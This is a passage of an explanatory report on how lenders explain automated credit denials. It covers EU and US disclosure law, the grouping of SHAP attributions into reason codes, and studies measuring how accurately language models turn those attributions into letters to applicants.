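European law comes closer to requiring an explanation of what would have changed the outcome. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the EU Court of Justice on February 27, 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The court held that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data were used and how. It said a complex formula would not be enough, but suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be.

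This is more than Regulation B requires, since a US lender can leave out how a factor counted. A lender can get this information by rerunning the model, but not from a ranking.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies credit scoring as high-risk. Its Article 86, as Van den Bulck and colleagues quote it, creates a right to a "clear and meaningful explanation" of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". As quoted, "the main elements" could mean either the largest contributions or the deciding features. No attribution describes the system's role. For example, SHAP values are the same whether a loan officer reviewed the model's score carefully or approved it without looking.

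A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require banks to disclose that they used AI, show customers all the data it used to deny them, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A list of data doesn't show what caused the denial or how much each item contributed to it. But it may work better than a ranking for finding errors, because a wrong entry appears on the list however small its share of the score. The four-factor applicant described earlier, whose notice left out a misreported utilization figure, could see that figure on the list. With a thousand variables, though, the customer might have to search for the mistake without any hint of where to look.

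### From shares to phrases

Suppose a lender has an additive model with eight features. The lender groups them into factors, as in the procedure of Nair and colleagues, and assigns each factor a standard phrase called a reason code. It then lists the codes for the top four factors in the denial notice.

| Feature | Share | Factor | Factor's share | Reason on the notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 0.7 | Revolving credit | 1.2 | 1. Revolving credit |
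| Card balance | 0.4 | | | |
| Card limit | 0.1 | | | |
| Accounts 30 days late | 0.5 | Late payments | 0.9 | 2. Late payments |
| Accounts 60 days late | 0.4 | | | |
| Age of oldest account | 0.8 | File age | 0.8 | 3. Length of credit history |
| Recent inquiries | 0.5 | New credit | 0.5 | 4. Recent applications for credit |
| Finance-company loans | 0.4 | Type of lender | 0.4 | none |

The age of the oldest account had the largest share of any single feature, but it falls to third place once the lender groups the others. The notice also omits the shares, so the applicant can't tell that the first factor counted more than twice as much as the fourth.

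Listing only four reasons can also leave out a deciding factor. Replacing the finance-company loans alone would have lowered the applicant's score by 0.4 points, enough for approval if the score was 0.3 points above the cutoff. In that case, all five factors were but-for factors, but the notice lists only four. In Pratama and Tseng's model, an applicant's four highest-ranked features accounted for 72.3 percent of the total size of the attributions on average, and the typical applicant needed six features to reach 80 percent.

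The broad phrase "revolving credit" leaves out even more detail. Suppose three people apply to three lenders that use the same reference, an approved applicant who owes $3,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit. Two of the lenders' models add 2.0 times utilization to the score. The third model adds 0.2 for every $1,000 of card debt and ignores the limit.

| Applicant | Debt and limit | What the model uses | Share of revolving credit | Share if the card company doubles the limit |
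|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $9,000 of $10,000 | utilization | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Ben | $2,700 of $3,000 | utilization | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Carla | $9,000 of $30,000 | balance | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Ana, Ben and Carla all get the same phrase. Ana owes three times as much as the reference. Ben owes less than the reference, and his problem is a low limit. Carla uses the same proportion of her credit as the reference, so "credit utilization too high" would be false for her, though true for the other two. A higher limit would help Ana and Ben but not Carla.

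The phrase also may not reveal the direction of the effect. An applicant who reads "length of credit history" will assume the history was too short. But in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, one applicant's long history raised the estimated risk. In an experiment by Cheon and colleagues, one person would have needed a lower income to be approved. If a lender wrote "income" on that person's notice, it would name a factor the model used, but the applicant would almost certainly misunderstand it.

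Regulation B limits vague wording. Its Appendix C, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, provides sample forms with checklists of reasons, but a lender may not tick the closest reason if it isn't the factor the lender used. A lender that considers only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". If it treats bank references and other references as separate factors, it has to disclose them separately.

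This can conflict with the advice to group correlated features, because large groups produce phrases like "revolving credit", which may be broader than what the lender scored. A lender could use the groups to choose the reasons, then use the features in each chosen group to find more specific wording. For Carla, that wording would be "amount owed on credit cards".

Some features are no more informative when the lender names them exactly. In Pratama and Tseng's model, the loan grade, which is the lender's own rating from A to G, had the second-largest attributions overall, while a record of a previous default ranked sixteenth out of 17. They explain this by the fact that the grade already reflects a borrower's credit history. A notice based on these attributions would name the grade and leave out the default. It would describe the model correctly, but the applicant would find out only that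 the lender had given them a bad rating. (Pratama and Tseng assume this connection from how grades work and don't measure how much of the grade comes from past defaults.)

When a lender uses a credit score bought from another company, a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, listing these factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the denial. An applicant may therefore receive two lists of reasons, one for the purchased score and one for the lender's decision, and their top entries may differ.

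### When a language model writes the explanation

Researchers have begun to use language models to turn attributions into letters that applicants can understand. The language model receives the top features and their SHAP values and writes a few paragraphs about them. This adds another step where the explanation can go wrong.

Language models can copy a feature ranking accurately. Geng and colleagues gave three language models the feature rankings from two credit models for 500 LendingClub loans and asked for the rankings back as lists. The 3,000 outputs contained one error, in which delinquencies in the past two years became delinquencies in the past two months. But the lists didn't include whether each feature helped or hurt the applicant, so the test couldn't detect mistakes about this, which matter most in a denial letter.

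Geng and colleagues also withheld the rankings and asked the language models to infer the four most important features from the borrower's data and the predicted risk. On average, between 6 and 52 percent of the features they named were in the credit model's actual top four. Picking four of the 24 features at random would have averaged 17 percent, so some results were worse than guessing. The best result came after the researchers showed the language model two worked examples. It is evidently easy to write a plausible account of why someone is a credit risk without knowing what the credit model did.

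A language model can give plausible reasons that don't match the attributions, even when it is given the attributions. Pratama and Tseng checked one text in detail. The applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the credit model put the risk of default at 94 percent. The text explained the risk by the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and venture plans. According to the attributions, only one of these, renting a home, had raised the risk, and the other three had lowered it. The text didn't mention the size of the loan, which had by far the largest attribution.

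This was a single example from a very small language model (2.7 billion parameters), so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. Pratama and Tseng recommend three automatic checks before a lender sends any text: whether every feature it mentions was among those supplied, whether it gives the correct direction for each feature's effect, and whether it includes the top feature. The text in this example failed all three. If a text fails, the lender would send a standard letter instead.

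Van den Bulck and colleagues measured how often language models make errors when explaining a model's decisions. From each of four datasets, including the German loan applications, they took 100 people the model had rejected and had five language models explain the decisions. Each prompt contained the person's data, the averages for accepted people, and the three features with the largest absolute SHAP values. Another language model then extracted the claims from each text so that the researchers could compare them with the originals. In a manual check of 100 texts, the extraction was fully correct for 94. The results for the German loans are below, as percentages of claims that were correct.

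| Language model | Feature's value | Direction of its effect | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | **98.0** | 84.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | **100** | 92.7 | **93.0** |
| Mistral Large | 90.0 | 81.0 | 72.3 |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7 | 67.8 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1 | 60.5 | 74.0 |

Even the model that was best at identifying directions ranked about one feature in six in the wrong position. Across all four datasets, most ranking errors had the right three features in the wrong order, which can put the wrong feature first.

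In 86 percent of the errors of direction, the text presented something that had counted in the person's favor as a reason for the rejection. In the German data, having no checking account lowered the estimated risk, as did a credit history labeled "critical". Both sound bad, and GPT-4o mini never described either correctly.

The prompt made this error more likely because the researchers chose the three features by absolute size, as some of the tools in the FinRegLab study did. A lender could remove the main opportunity for this mistake by passing on only the features that raised the score. The larger models made far fewer errors than the small ones, and none of the five was among the strongest available when the study appeared in November 2026, so newer models may do better.

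### Differences between social groups

Van den Bulck and colleagues also compared the texts written for different groups of people. The credit model had not used sex or age, but the researchers included them in some of the prompts. This made little difference to the accuracy of the texts. Accuracy differed between groups because the values that triggered errors were more common in some groups than in others.

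For the German loans, GPT-4o mini tended to call the checking account the most important factor whatever the SHAP values were. It did this for both men and women, but the checking account actually ranked first for 57 percent of the men and only 38 percent of the women. As a result, the texts identified the top feature correctly for 90 percent of the men and 65 percent of the women.

None of the 19 significant differences in accuracy involved the two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1. Their texts did differ in content or tone when the prompt revealed a person's group. In the law school data, for instance, 38 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's texts for non-white applicants included an assurance that race or gender had played no role, compared with 12 percent for white applicants. Because texts were limited to 250 words, those with this assurance covered fewer of the applicant's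 other features.

The researchers found no significant differences with the two most expensive models and no information about group membership. But each dataset had only 100 people, and the German sample included only 40 women, so the study could have missed moderate differences. Van den Bulck and colleagues also didn't examine whether the credit model or the SHAP values treated the groups equally, since they took both as given.

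### An accurate text about a misleading ranking

For the same reason, a letter could get a perfect score in their study and still give the wrong reason for the decision. The researchers counted a statement as correct if it matched the SHAP values, so a statement that repeated an error in the ranking would still count as correct.

The letter in the first section that blamed the German applicant's 48-month loan shows how this can happen. Its average loan length for approved applicants came from the prompt, but its ranking came from TreeSHAP, which ordinarily compares an applicant with all the training data, including people the model would reject. Seeing the two together, a reader would assume that loan length ranked first in a comparison with approved applicants, though nobody had checked whether it did.

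A letter also contains more claims than a reason code. If Ines's notice listed only "credit utilization", the lender would be claiming little more than that it scored utilization and found it important. Suppose a language model instead wrote: "Your high card balances were the main reason for our decision. Had they been lower, you would have qualified, and paying them down will make you a safer borrower." All of this sounds like it restates the top-ranked feature, and it would pass the three checks that Pratama and Tseng propose.

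The ranking supports only the first of these claims, and only if "main reason" means the largest contribution. The lender would still have denied Ines if her utilization had been 30 percent, the reference value, and running the model cannot test whether she would become a safer borrower.
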